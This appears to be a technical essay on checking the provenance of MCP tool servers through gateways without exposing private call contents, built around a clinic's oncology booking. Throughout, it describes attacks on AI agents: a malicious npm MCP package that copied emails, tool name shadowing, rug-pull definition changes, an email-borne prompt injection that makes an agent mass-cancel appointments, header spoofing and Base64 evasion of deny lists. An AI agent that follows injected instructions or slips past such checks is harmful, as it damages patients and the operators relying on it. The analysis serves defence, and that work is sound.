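# Verifying where an AI agent's tools come from without revealing the tool call

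## How a tool call passes through a gateway, and what can be checked

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model picks the next step of a task and carries it out by calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a booking. Tool servers are programs that offer one or more tools and run them on request. The company that runs a server often has no connection with the people who run the agent. Those people have an interest in knowing the tool's provenance, meaning who published or operates it and whether it is the version the publisher released.

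Organisations with many agents may place a gateway between the agents and the tool servers. A gateway can admit, refuse, route or record calls, so it is a convenient place to check provenance once for all the agents. However, a third party may also read what the agents are doing there. A gateway that reads more of a call can apply more rules, but its operator also learns more about the caller's business. Engineers have proposed several ways around this trade-off, using certificates, access tokens, signed documents, special hardware and cryptographic proofs.

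### Listing tools and calling one

Much of this work builds on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Its main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application that runs the agent, such as Visual Studio Code or Claude Desktop, is called the host, and it keeps one connection for each server it uses (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*). Some servers run on the same machine as the host and exchange messages with it over a local pipe, so those messages don't pass through a network gateway. This section covers remote servers, which receive requests over HTTP.

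In a hypothetical example, a clinic runs an agent that handles appointments, and a hospital group operates the booking server. All the agent's traffic to outside tools passes through a gateway run by a separate company with no medical role.

The host first sends the booking server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of tool definitions. According to the specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the arguments the tool accepts. It may also have a display title, icons, an output schema and notes on the tool's behaviour. The schema for one of the hospital group's tools, `schedule_oncology_visit`, requires a patient number and a date. The host adds this tool's definition to those from its other servers and shows the model the combined list.

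Now a receptionist asks the agent to book a patient in for 12 November. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the host sends a `tools/call` request. Leaving out the metadata fields that the protocol also requires, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "schedule_oncology_visit",
    "arguments": {
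      "patient_number": "48213",
      "date": "2026-11-12"
    }
  }
}
```

The server makes the booking and returns a result, which the host passes to the model. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into seven steps, from connecting to the servers to showing the user an answer. Only the listing, the call and the result travel between the host and the tool server. The receptionist's request and the model's choice stay on the host's side, so a gateway receives the agent's call but not the reason for it.

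Older versions of MCP opened with a handshake and then kept a session going. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both, so each request is now self-contained. A gateway that checks a server once and admits later calls to it based on that check must keep its own record of the decision, because there is no session to attach it to. Under the specification, a server must not vary its list of tools from one connection to the next, but it may vary the list with the caller's authorization. A gateway that fetches the list under its own account may therefore get a different list from the clinic's, even if the server follows the specification.

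The list also reveals much less than the call. A tool definition describes the hospital group's software and contains nothing about any patient, and a server can even mark the list as public for caching. The tool name in a call is enough to do harm, even if the arguments are encrypted. Anyone who reads `schedule_oncology_visit` and knows which clinic sent it knows that one of that clinic's patients probably has cancer, or that a doctor suspects it.

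The arguments reveal more than the tool name alone. The gateway company can't tell at first who patient 48213 is, but the number stays the same from call to call, so a log of tool names and patient numbers becomes a treatment history. Six oncology visits at three-week intervals look a lot like chemotherapy. If the agent later calls a text-message tool with the same patient number and a telephone number, the company can find out who the patient is. The reply can also reveal information, since a booking confirmation will normally mention the department. Even a failed call may be revealing, because the specification's sample error for an unknown tool repeats the name that the caller sent.

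### Where the gateway stands

In *Deployment Scenarios and Gap Analysis for AI Agent Gateway*, Dunbar, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why anyone would want a gateway. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet's standards body, and not a standard. A developer who calls one well-known weather service with a token does not need a gateway. They argue that an organisation with many agents, vendors and tenants does, because otherwise every team has to build its own access control and audit log, and these will become inconsistent. They define the gateway as working on metadata, routing events and authorization decisions, not on encrypted content.

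That does not settle the privacy problem, because people disagree about what counts as metadata. A network engineer would treat a tool's name as routing information, but the name can nearly reveal a patient's diagnosis. It is more useful to ask what the gateway can read, which depends on where the encryption begins and ends.

*The gateway ends the encrypted connection.* The clinic's host opens a connection to the gateway under TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, and the gateway opens a second one to the tool server. Between the two connections, the gateway holds the message in memory as plain text, so it can read the tool's name, the arguments and the result, apply any rule to them, and change them. The host doesn't receive the tool server's own certificate and authenticates only the gateway. The clinic therefore has to trust the gateway company to keep the call confidential and to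 have checked the tool server's identity.

*The gateway relays encrypted traffic.* One TLS connection runs from the host to the tool server, and the gateway passes the bytes along without being able to decrypt them. It still sees the server's network address, usually its hostname, and the size and timing of the messages. It can refuse a server that is not on its list, but it cannot allow one tool and refuse another on the same server because it cannot tell which is being called. How much privacy this gives the clinic depends on how many different tools the server offers. If there are forty, an oncology booking looks roughly like a flu jab booking to the gateway. But Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a survey of 1,470 servers from two public registries, found that most had four tools or fewer. On a server of that size, the hostname may reveal nearly as much as the tool's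 name.

*The gateway receives only selected fields.* The host, or another component under the clinic's control, gives the gateway part of the call and encrypts the rest so that only the tool server can decrypt it. It might share the server's identity and the tool's name but not the patient number. It might instead share a value computed from the call, such as a proof that the tool is on an approved list, without revealing which tool it is.

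A gateway that routes tool calls by their headers can usually read the rest of the call too. MCP now copies the tool's name into an HTTP header so that intermediaries can route a request without parsing its body, as Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) explains. But https encrypts the headers together with the body, so a gateway that reads the header has already decrypted the request and could also read patient number 48213, even if it is set up to read only the header. To make the number unreadable to the gateway, the host must encrypt the arguments separately, with a key that the gateway lacks. A promise not to read the arguments has some value, especially if a contract backs it, but the protection then depends on the gateway company's conduct rather than on the mathematics of encryption.

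### How a tool can be other than it seems

Tools' provenance needs checking because the contents of a tool list are the server's own claims about itself, which may be unreliable. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out that MCP has no step at which a host decides whether it may use a given server, and that a typical host shows the model every tool the server advertises. Metere works for the company whose product the paper describes, but *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) makes much the same criticism, that MCP's tool definitions contain nothing that would let a client verify their authenticity or integrity. This leads to three kinds of problems.

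**Impersonation** is passing off a server, or the software for one, as the work of someone who did not make it. Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses, warned its users about a package named "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public repository of JavaScript software. Postmark had never published its MCP server there. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, which relied on the security firm Koi Security, the impostor had copied a legitimate project of the same name and added one line of code that sent him a blind copy of every email that went through the server. The package had 1,500 downloads a week.

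Papers do not name this consistently. Bhatt and colleagues classify it as "tool poisoning", a term that Zhao and colleagues use for any malicious server that alters how an agent uses its tools. The term "impersonation" is narrower and clearer.

**Name shadowing** happens when two servers offer tools with the same name and the host sends a call to the wrong one. MCP doesn't require a registry of names, and its specification only recommends that names be unique within one server. Suppose the clinic also uses a patient-transport firm whose server starts listing its own `schedule_oncology_visit` tool. The host's combined list now has two tools with that name, and the call to schedule patient 48213's appointment may go to the transport firm. Metere describes the deliberate version, in which a hostile server registers a familiar name to capture calls. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment* explains why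 filters miss it.

According to the full study, *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the attack needs no instruction text, so a filter that searches descriptions for suspicious wording will find nothing.

Most collisions are probably accidents. Microsoft's survey found them among 775 tools, and 32 different servers had a tool named "search". OpenAI's kit for building agents raises an error when names collide, while Claude Code adds a unique prefix to each name. The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends a prefix, but warns against building it from the name a server gives itself, since two servers may use the same one. In shadowing, both servers can be genuine, so verifying the transport firm's identity does not help the gateway. It has to check that the tool and the server together match what the clinic meant to call.

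**Changing a tool's definition after approval** is called a "rug pull". The clinic reviews `schedule_oncology_visit` in March and approves it. In June the server lists a tool with the same name, but the description now includes an instruction to send the patient's home address, and the schema has a field for it. A server that has declared that its tool list can change should notify subscribed clients when it does. But the protocol doesn't require a host to ask for approval again, and a hostile server can choose not to send the notice. In Microsoft's survey, only 226 of the 1,470 servers declared that their list could change. *Same Name, Different Server* is a much larger and more recent count.

 
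That census, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), covered 21,643 MCP servers and concluded that the instability of the ecosystem is structural.

A tool's behaviour can also change while its definition stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that fetches a new picture each day. Weeks after the user approves it, the provider changes the server code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The tool is still labelled version 1.0. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, counts both kinds of change as rug pulls, along with a compromised dependency and a server address that moves to an attacker's machine. But they are different problems for verification, because comparing definitions exposes the clinic's altered schema and misses the change to the wallpaper tool. The Postmark impostor's attack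 seems to have been closer to the wallpaper case. He built up trust over 15 versions, then added the line that copied the emails in the next one, 1.0.16.

### What each kind of proof establishes

Five kinds of evidence recur in the proposals. They support different statements about different parties, though people often treat them as stronger and weaker versions of a single thing, "verification".

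A **hash** is a short value, commonly 256 bits long, that a hash function *H* computes from data of any length. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. Suppose the clinic stores *H*(*d*) for the definition *d* that it approved, and the server later sends a definition *d′*. If *H*(*d′*) = *H*(*d*), the clinic can conclude that the two definitions are identical, byte for byte. The match doesn't show who wrote the definition or whether the code behind it has changed. Listing the same fields in a different order also changes the hash, so both sides need to agree on a fixed way of writing the definition.

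Hashing a tool's name does not reliably hide it. If the clinic sends the gateway *H*("schedule_oncology_visit") instead of the name, the gateway can hash every name on the hospital group's tool list and look for a match. The clinic can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the name before hashing it.

A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The publisher keeps a private key *sk* and gives out the matching public key *pk*. The publisher computes a signature *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) on a message *m*, and anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*), which succeeds only if a holder of *sk* signed exactly *m*. A valid signature on the definition of `schedule_oncology_visit` is therefore evidence about who published it, provided that the clinic knows whose key it is and nobody has stolen the key. The signature does not show that the definition is current, because an old signature stays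 valid on an old definition. It also does not show that the tool's description is true. A signature check might have exposed the Postmark impostor, but only if Postmark had signed its releases and users had known to expect a signature.

A **certificate** is a signed statement by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a certain name, usually an internet domain. Since anyone can copy a certificate, a server also has to prove during the TLS handshake that it holds the matching private key. Together, these establish that the host, or a gateway that ends the connection, has reached a machine controlled by the holder of that domain's key. They don't verify the server's individual tools. As Metere writes, "A valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate," so somebody still has to decide which names and signing keys to accept. The set of keys that a verifier accepts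 is its trust root. Metere proposes adding a document endorsing the server, signed with a key from the trust root.

An **access token** gives the tool server a way to check the caller. An authorization service issues it, usually for a short period, to show that the bearer has permission to do something, such as book appointments for this clinic. If the hospital group's server accepts the clinic's token, this doesn't show the clinic that the server is genuine, because an impostor could accept it too. Bhatt and colleagues propose also using signed tokens to give the caller information about a tool, namely its declared permissions, but that is an addition to ordinary practice. Tokens also create a risk at a gateway, because many of them work for anyone who has a copy, and a gateway that ends the encrypted connection has one.

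**Remote attestation** is evidence about the software a machine is running. Suitable hardware in the machine hashes the software that has been loaded and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer usually vouches for. A distant party can then compare that hash with the hash of the software it expects. The evidence applies to one machine at about the time of signing. Of the five kinds of evidence, this is the only one that provides information about the code behind a tool definition. It could catch the altered wallpaper tool if the user knew the hash of the unaltered version. It does not establish that the expected software is any good. The clinic can also use attestation to check whether the gateway machine that reads its calls is running a program that does not retain them afterwards.

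There is no set rule for who must check this evidence. The clinic's own host could check the signature on a tool definition before sending anything and give the gateway only the result, or the gateway could do all the checking and see the whole call. For any such arrangement, we need to know whether the gateway confirms the server's name, the tool's definition, or the running code, and what it learns about patient 48213 in the process.

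## The case for letting the gateway read tool names and arguments

The simplest arrangement lets the gateway read the whole call. Many useful rules apply to a specific tool or argument, and a gateway can't enforce them without reading tool names and arguments.

Suppose the clinic's agent reads an email that contains a hidden instruction to cancel every appointment in November. The hospital group's server is genuine, its certificate is valid, and its `cancel_visit` tool works as defined, so every provenance check passes. The only sign of trouble is in the calls, which cancel forty appointments in two minutes for patients nobody at the clinic has mentioned. A gateway that reads calls can stop after the fifth cancellation or ask a person to confirm each one, but a gateway that only relays encrypted bytes can't distinguish the cancellations from the traffic of a busy morning.

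Microsoft makes this argument for its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that checks tool calls against rules. MCP has no built-in step for deciding, before a call runs, whether the agent may use that tool with those arguments. A developer could put the rules in the model's prompt instead, but models don't reliably obey them. Microsoft tested this approach with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reports a violation rate of 26.67%. It interprets this as more than one in four attacks succeeding, which would mean 12 of the 45. The test was small and run in-house by a company with a product to promote, and another model might do much better. But a clinic could hardly accept even a tenth of that rate if violations meant cancelled cancer appointments.

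The result supports putting a check outside the model, but it doesn't show that the check should run on another company's machine, since the clinic's own host can also read every tool name and argument.

### What the July 2026 revision put in the headers

Before the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, a gateway had to hold a request and parse its JSON body to identify the tool it called. Tigera, a network security vendor, wrote in *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* that equipment that couldn't parse the body was "simply blind". The revision removed the need for parsing by adding the tool-name header described earlier, along with a few others. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists this among the "minor changes". Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026), the proposal behind the change (SEP-2243), gives the detailed reasoning.

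Two of the headers are required. `Mcp-Method` goes on every request and gives its type, such as `tools/call`. `Mcp-Name` goes on every tool call and gives the tool's name. On requests to read a resource, it gives the resource's full address, which may be a file path. A server must reject a request that lacks a required header, so the clinic can't keep a tool's name out of the headers by omitting `Mcp-Name`.

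Arguments can go into headers too. A server adds a property called `x-mcp-header` to a parameter in the tool's schema, and the host must then copy that parameter's value into a header whose name begins with `Mcp-Param-`. The proposal's main example is a database tool with a `region` parameter. A load balancer, which spreads requests across machines, needs the region to route a request to a cluster in Oregon or one in Belgium. Other examples use a customer's account name and a request's priority. Only parameters that hold text, whole numbers or true-or-false values can be marked this way, and a host must drop any tool whose markings break the rules.

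Now suppose that a developer at the hospital group marks `patient_number` in this way, so that a load balancer can send each patient's requests to the machine that holds the record. The specification advises against marking personal information, but this is a recommendation and the protocol has no means of detecting a breach. The receptionist's booking then looks like this, with the access token shortened:

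```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: booking.hospital.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJ...
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: schedule_oncology_visit
Mcp-Param-Patient: 48213

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "schedule_oncology_visit",
    "arguments": {
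      "patient_number": "48213",
      "date": "2026-11-12"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "clinic-scheduler",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

If the gateway ends the TLS connection, its components hold different parts of this request, and for different lengths of time:

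| Component | What it needs | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The headers, to route the request | The whole request in memory, including the date and the access token, and later the reply |
| Rate limiter | Something to count by | A running count for the clinic and `schedule_oncology_visit`, and for patient 48213 if the operator counts by patient |
| Access log | Whichever fields the operator chose | Typically the time, the caller's address and `POST /mcp`; also the tool's name and 48213 if the operator adds the new headers |

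The log matters most for the patient, because its entries can last for years. The working group considered putting the tool's name in the web address, and listed as an advantage that servers typically log addresses by default, which helps with debugging. It chose headers instead, mainly to avoid a major update to every existing server. As a side effect, a gateway with default settings probably doesn't log `schedule_oncology_visit`. But according to the proposal, the headers are partly meant for monitoring tools, so many operators will presumably log them.

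### Why the header and the body must agree

If a gateway checks only the header and the server acts on the body, the gateway could approve one tool while the server runs another. A compromised agent might send `Mcp-Name: get_opening_hours` above a body that names `cancel_visit`. The gateway would let the request through and the server would cancel the appointment. Model Context Protocol calls this header spoofing and lists other uses for it, such as evading a rate limit by posing as another customer.

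Any server that processes the body must therefore compare the two and reject a request in which they differ, returning HTTP status 400 and the error code -32020, `HeaderMismatch`. Model Context Protocol records that this code was changed from the accepted proposal's original -32001, so a gateway that watches for these errors may need to recognise both codes.

The rule works against a dishonest caller if the server is honest and up to date. A hostile server can ignore it, but such a server could do anything under any tool name anyway. Older servers are a more practical worry because earlier versions of MCP had no such rule. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that a gateway with rules based on these headers check the protocol version and refuse requests from before the change. A gateway can avoid depending on the server by parsing the body and making the comparison itself, but then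 it has to read everything, which the headers were supposed to make unnecessary.

Matching values can also both be wrong. Suppose the booking tool had a `clinic_id` parameter, also copied into a header, and a malicious email led the agent to fill in another clinic's number. The header and body would still match. According to the proposal's security section, a model or a malicious client may have influenced the arguments, so gateways and servers must not trust the copied values when they make security decisions. They have to check a value such as an account number separately against what the authenticated user may access. The headers are adequate for routing requests and refusing forbidden tools, but they are a poor basis for granting access.

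Some copied values look scrambled, which could give a false impression of privacy. HTTP headers can safely carry only a limited set of plain characters. Line breaks are especially dangerous because the text after one could be read as a new header. When a value contains an accented letter or a line break, the host converts it to Base64, a way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters, and puts it between the markers `=?base64?` and `?=`. If a host did this to patient number 48213, the header would contain `=?base64?NDgyMTM=?=`. Base64 uses no key, so anyone can convert `NDgyMTM=` back to 48213. The proposal describes it as "merely an encoding, not encryption". The working group considered encoding every copied argument but decided against it because gateways would no longer be able to read ordinary values without decoding them.

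Base64 can also hide a forbidden tool name from a gateway. In one of the proposal's test cases, a server decodes an encoded "Hello", which never needed encoding, and then validates it as usual. A caller could encode `cancel_visit` in the same way. A gateway that compares the raw header with a list of forbidden names would find no match, and the server would decode the name and run the tool. Gateways must therefore decode before they compare. A list of permitted names is safer, since a gateway that fails to decode will refuse the call. The proposal is also inconsistent about the `base64` marker. Its text requires lower case, but one of its tests requires servers to accept `BASE64`, so a gateway built to the text and a server built to the test would read the same header differently. The current specification requires lower case.

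### A gateway that decides on names and arguments

Microsoft's toolkit shows what a gateway does with this information. The software was in public preview in April 2026, and its gateway design is a draft specification, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025). Before forwarding a call, the gateway goes through these steps in order:

1. It refuses the call if the tool's name is on a deny list.
2. If an allow list exists and the name isn't on it, the gateway refuses the call.
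3. If the name is on a list of sensitive tools, the gateway passes the agent's identity, the tool's name and the arguments to an approval function. Any answer except "approved" blocks the call, and so does the absence of an approval function.
4. It refuses the call if the agent has used up its budget. The draft's rate limiter allows 100 calls in five minutes by default.
5. Otherwise it forwards the call.

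An error at any step also leads to a refusal. But the allow list is empty by default, and an empty list permits every tool that isn't on the deny list. If an operator never fills it in, any new tool that a server adds will get through. Metere's mcp-attested uses a closed list instead.

The clinic could put `schedule_oncology_visit` on the sensitive list and have the approval function show the receptionist the message "Book patient 48213 for 12 November?" This would catch a wrong patient number, which no check on the tool's name could find. The clinic would also need a separate allow list for each server, because the lists contain only tool names. With a single list, the transport firm's copy of `schedule_oncology_visit` would pass too. The draft recommends a way to attach a policy to one server.

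Most of these steps don't use the arguments. The deny and allow lists need only the tool's name, and the budget needs only the agent's identity. Arguments matter when somebody has to approve a call, when the gateway scans them for dangerous patterns (which it does by default), and when an organisation writes its own rules about them. Microsoft reports that evaluating typical rules adds less than a millisecond to a call, so speed isn't much of a reason to avoid inspection. But a clinic could get a good part of the toolkit's protection from a gateway that read only the tool's name.

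The toolkit's redaction does little for the patient's privacy. It applies to the server's reply, which the gateway scans for planted instructions, leaked credentials, suspicious web addresses and personal details such as email addresses and credit card numbers. By default, the gateway blocks a reply that contains any of these, but an operator can set it to black out the text or only log the problem. Blacking out text limits what the agent receives, but the gateway has already read the original. The scan would probably miss both a short patient number, which doesn't look like a credit card number, and the word "oncology", which isn't the kind of personal detail it looks for. Source code that appears to belong to the same toolkit, Docs.rs' *agentmesh 3.2.2*, contains another redactor that replaces API keys, bearer tokens, database connection strings and other secrets. This is a sensible precaution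 against stolen passwords, but the patient's booking contains no such secrets.

The audit record keeps far more. Every decision produces an entry, whether the gateway allowed the call or refused it, and the arguments are a required field. The entry for the clinic's booking would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "timestamp": 1791364320.0,
  "agent_id": "clinic-scheduler",
  "tool_name": "schedule_oncology_visit",
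  "parameters": {
    "patient_number": "48213",
    "date": "2026-11-12"
  },
  "allowed": true,
  "reason": "approved by callback",
  "approval_status": "approved"
}
```

The gateway logs `parameters` even when it needed only the tool's name to decide. An operator can also send each entry to an outside log system, which gives another company a copy. Microsoft describes the toolkit's logs as append-only and hash-chained, so each entry depends on a hash of the one before. This makes tampering easy to detect, but it also makes it hard to remove one patient's entries later without breaking the chain. An organisation with duties to keep records may want such a log, but it should know that it is building a store of medical information. The draft requires less for replies: the tool's name, the agent, the scan result and the action taken, but not the text of the reply.

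Even with this access, the toolkit misses attacks that involve several calls. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit doesn't detect when individually permitted actions are malicious in combination. If the clinic allows one tool that lists appointments and another that sends text messages, an agent can fetch the oncology list and text it to a stranger. A rule about telephone numbers might stop this, but only if someone had thought to write it. The access also creates a privacy risk, because a curious employee could use the operator's log to follow patient 48213 for months.

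### When an outsider runs the gateway

The privacy objection is that inspection gives the gateway company the patient's number, department and appointment date, which it does not need to know. Supporters of inspection have three reasonable replies, but each is weaker when an outside company runs the gateway.

One reply is that the gateway often belongs to the organisation whose calls it reads. A hospital that inspects its own staff's requests learns little that it doesn't already have. Microsoft's toolkit can work this way, since a developer can call its gateway from the agent's own program, and the arguments then go no further than they would have anyway. But the checks can also run on a separate network gateway, and *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (Posta, 2026) demonstrates one, agentgateway, that consults the toolkit for its decisions. Microsoft's guide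 to its Foundry platform routes agents' tool traffic through a cloud-hosted gateway. The customer sets the policies there, but the machine that reads the calls belongs to a cloud provider. The reply fails for the clinic in the example because it is in the same position.

Another reply is that TLS still protects the call on its way to and from the gateway. It does, so someone listening on the clinic's wifi can't read the new headers or the body. The proposal describes load balancers having to end TLS and parse the body, which can give the impression that the headers solve both problems, but they remove only the parsing. The gateway company still decrypts the call, and the clinic's objection was about that company.

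The remaining reply, that argument headers are optional, is true only for the server. A host that talks to the server over HTTP must support them. If the hospital group marks the patient number, the clinic's host has to copy it into a header, because the server must reject a request that has the value in its body but no matching header. The clinic can refuse to use the tool if it notices the marking, but it may not notice one that is added later. The clinic's next call would then fail with a mismatch error, and the specification recommends that the host fetch the new tool list, add the missing header and try again. A host that does this automatically will start putting patient numbers in headers without asking anyone at the clinic.

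The gateway company can still see an unmarked argument, but the number is less likely to end up in a log. The tool's name lacks even that protection because `Mcp-Name` is required.

The clinic and the hospital group could, in principle, get around this within MCP. The server could offer a single tool with an uninformative name such as `submit`, whose only argument is an encrypted string containing the real tool's name and the patient's details. The header rules don't seem to forbid this. The gateway would see `submit` for both oncology visits and flu jabs, but it couldn't block `cancel_visit` or detect forty cancellations, which were the reasons for letting it read calls.

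It is also doubtful that an outsider could enforce many argument rules well. To check that 48213 is one of the clinic's patients, the gateway company would need the clinic's patient list, which would reveal even more to it. The clinic's host already has access to the list and could apply the rule itself. However, an attacker who takes over the host can skip a check that runs inside it, but not a gateway that is the only route out. A clinic worried about this could run its own separate checkpoint for the arguments and use the outside company only to confirm that the booking server is genuine.

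## The case for checking only the tool server's credentials

A gateway company needs much less information to confirm that the booking server is genuine than to check a booking. It needs the server's address and some signed evidence about the server, and it can leave the call encrypted. Supporters want the gateway to decide from credentials and other metadata. Someone who already has the tool's name or the patient's number would then check those details.

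### Why leave the content encrypted

Dunbar and colleagues argue for this with an example from banking. Before a company sells its shares to the public, a sponsor institution has to check the company's bank transactions, and the records may be spread across many member banks of the Chinese payment network UnionPay. In their scenario, agents belonging to the sponsor, UnionPay and the banks request and return bank statements through gateways. The statements contain personal, corporate and transaction data that the intermediaries don't need to read.

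Before a bank admits an agent, it wants to know who owns the agent, whether it has passed a security review, whether it is active or suspended, and who may call it. Most of this information isn't in the messages. For monitoring, a gateway has routing events, authorization decisions, timings and error codes. The clinic's gateway company could likewise keep a record of who runs the hospital group's server and who approved it, and check that record whenever the clinic's host requests a connection.

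This is a good argument about admitting and suspending servers, but the draft also gives the gateway jobs that need more information. One is deciding whether an agent may invoke a particular capability, which requires someone to tell the gateway which capability it is. For robots and other machines, the gateway should also derive or verify an identifier for the exact action and compare it with evidence that a person approved that action. The identifier can be a hash of the request, but if the request is encrypted and the host supplies the hash, the gateway can't check that the hash matches the request. Dunbar and colleagues rule out decrypting the content, but their gateway would still have a fair amount of information about some calls.

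The draft by Dunbar and colleagues has little formal standing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, lists version 04 of 14 August 2026 as an individual draft, meaning no working group has adopted it. Its security considerations section contains only "TBD". The text is also changing quickly, since *Deployment Scenarios, Gap Analysis, Requirement* (Dunbar, Wang and Liu, 2026), a set of slides from July, still presented version 02. *Agent Gateway Scenario Analysis and Functional Requirements for Cross-Domain Multi-Agent Communication* (Miao, Chen and Yan, 2026) describes the gateway differently, as a "protocol termination layer", which normally means that it decodes the messages.

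### Three questions about a server

People use "verifying a server" for three different checks, which Metere separates:

| Question | Usual evidence | Who issues it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the connection reach the named server? | TLS certificate | A certificate authority | The host, or a gateway that ends the connection |
| May this caller use the server? | Access token | An authorization service that the server trusts | The tool server |
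| Has the caller's organisation approved this server as a source of tools? | Signed admission document | A signer in the organisation's trust root | The host or the gateway |

The patient-transport firm's server could have a valid certificate and accept the clinic's access token even if nobody at the clinic had approved the server for oncology bookings.

An ordinary access token under OAuth, the standard that MCP uses for authorization, only gives the server information about the caller, though it is easy to mistake for a check on the whole connection. Servers need to check callers because strangers can send requests to any remote server. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) notes that such a server has the same authentication and access-control needs as an ordinary web application.

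LiteLLM's *MCP Zero Trust Auth (JWT Signer)* documents a gateway feature that signs every outgoing tool call with a token, valid for five minutes by default. The tool server checks the signature against the gateway's public key and rejects requests that bypassed the gateway. This protects the server from unauthorised callers but doesn't give the caller any information about the server.

The default token also contains the tool's name. For the clinic's booking, its list of permissions would include `mcp:tools/schedule_oncology_visit:call`, so the gateway has to know the name to write the token. An operator can instead use a fixed list that gives general permission to call tools, but the token is then no longer limited to one tool.

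A token that told the clinic something about the server would have to go the other way. Its issuer would have to be someone the clinic trusts, and it would need to contain:

- the identity of the server and its publisher
- the hostnames at which it is valid
- what the issuer has approved the server to do, or what data it may receive
- an issue date and an expiry date
- the issuer's signature over all of this.

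An ordinary bearer token wouldn't work, because the server has to show it to every caller, and a dishonest caller could copy it to their own server. The issuer must therefore bind the token to something that only the real server can prove it controls. This could be a hostname, which the server proves it controls using its TLS certificate. It could also be a public key, in which case the checker sends a fresh random number and the server signs it with the matching private key. If the token is also meant to cover individual tools, it has to include hashes of their definitions, which is a different proposal.

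### How mcp-attested admits a server

Metere's system, mcp-attested, uses a document with most of these fields. "Attested" here means that somebody has signed a statement about the server, with no hardware involved. The system is part of Enclawed, a security-hardened agent platform, and Metere says it runs in production.

The host fetches the document from a fixed path on the server, `/.well-known/enclawed-clearance.json`. The hospital group's might look like this:

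```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "mcp.hospital.booking",
  "publisher": "hospital-group",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "clearance": "SENSITIVE-PHI",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["booking.hospital.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "hospital-group-2026",
  "signature": "<Ed25519 signature in Base64>"
}
```

The server's credentials don't mention any tool, caller or patient. The `clearance` field gives the most sensitive class of data that the server may handle. Enclawed's built-in healthcare scheme has five levels, ranked from 0 to 4: PUBLIC, INTERNAL, PHI (protected health information), SENSITIVE-PHI and RESEARCH-EMBARGOED. A server at level *s* meets a required level *r* if rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*). If a clinic requires SENSITIVE-PHI for its booking server, a server cleared only for PHI fails, because 2 is less than 3.

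The trust root is a list of signers. Each entry has a key's identifier, the public key, the levels that the signer may vouch for and, optionally, an expiry date. In this example the hospital group signs its own document, and the signature counts only because the clinic approved the group as a signer by adding its key to the list. The strict version of Enclawed locks the list at startup so that an attacker can't add a signer while the program is running.

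The host then makes these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. It can fetch and parse the document.
2. `capabilities` includes `mcp-server`. Enclawed uses the same format to sign software extensions, so this prevents a mix-up.
3. The document has a key identifier and a signature.
4. The key is in the trust root.
5. The key has not expired.
6. The key may vouch for the level that the document claims.
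7. The signature is valid for the document's exact contents.
8. The claimed level is at least the required one.
9. The server's hostname is on the signed list, if the document has one.

Check 6 prevents a publisher from claiming a higher level than its key is approved for. If the clinic has approved the transport firm's key only up to INTERNAL, the firm can't get a SENSITIVE-PHI document accepted, even with a valid signature. Check 9 has a gap because the hostname list is optional. Without the list, a copy of the hospital group's document on someone else's server passes all nine checks. The clinic would be wise to refuse documents that omit the list.

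Only the strict version refuses to proceed when verification fails. The open version logs a warning and reports the failure, but the host may go ahead anyway.

Even after admitting a server, the host allows only the tools on its list for that server, and it refuses any other tool before sending anything over the network. It also repeats the admission check at every call.

Metere built the system so that Enclawed's agent could use Google's Gmail server, which publishes no such document. Enclawed therefore signs its own extension, called a bridge, which registers Google's address and a list of permitted tools such as `search_threads` and `create_draft`. The bridge can skip the document check, although the log still records the admission. If a malicious email causes the model to call `delete_everything`, the host blocks the call because the tool isn't on the list. This protection is useful,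 but it comes from Enclawed's own list and Google's ordinary TLS certificate, so the case that motivated the system barely uses the new server credential.

### What the tests add

Metere reports that all 48 of the system's automated tests pass. In the admission tests, the host accepted two valid documents and refused 12 invalid ones, each at the expected check. In a larger test, a small language model, Llama 3.2, generated 27,025 distinct tool names designed to get past the tool list, using tricks such as extra spaces, look-alike letters and added commands. It also generated 14,378 distinct forged documents, and the system denied every name and document.

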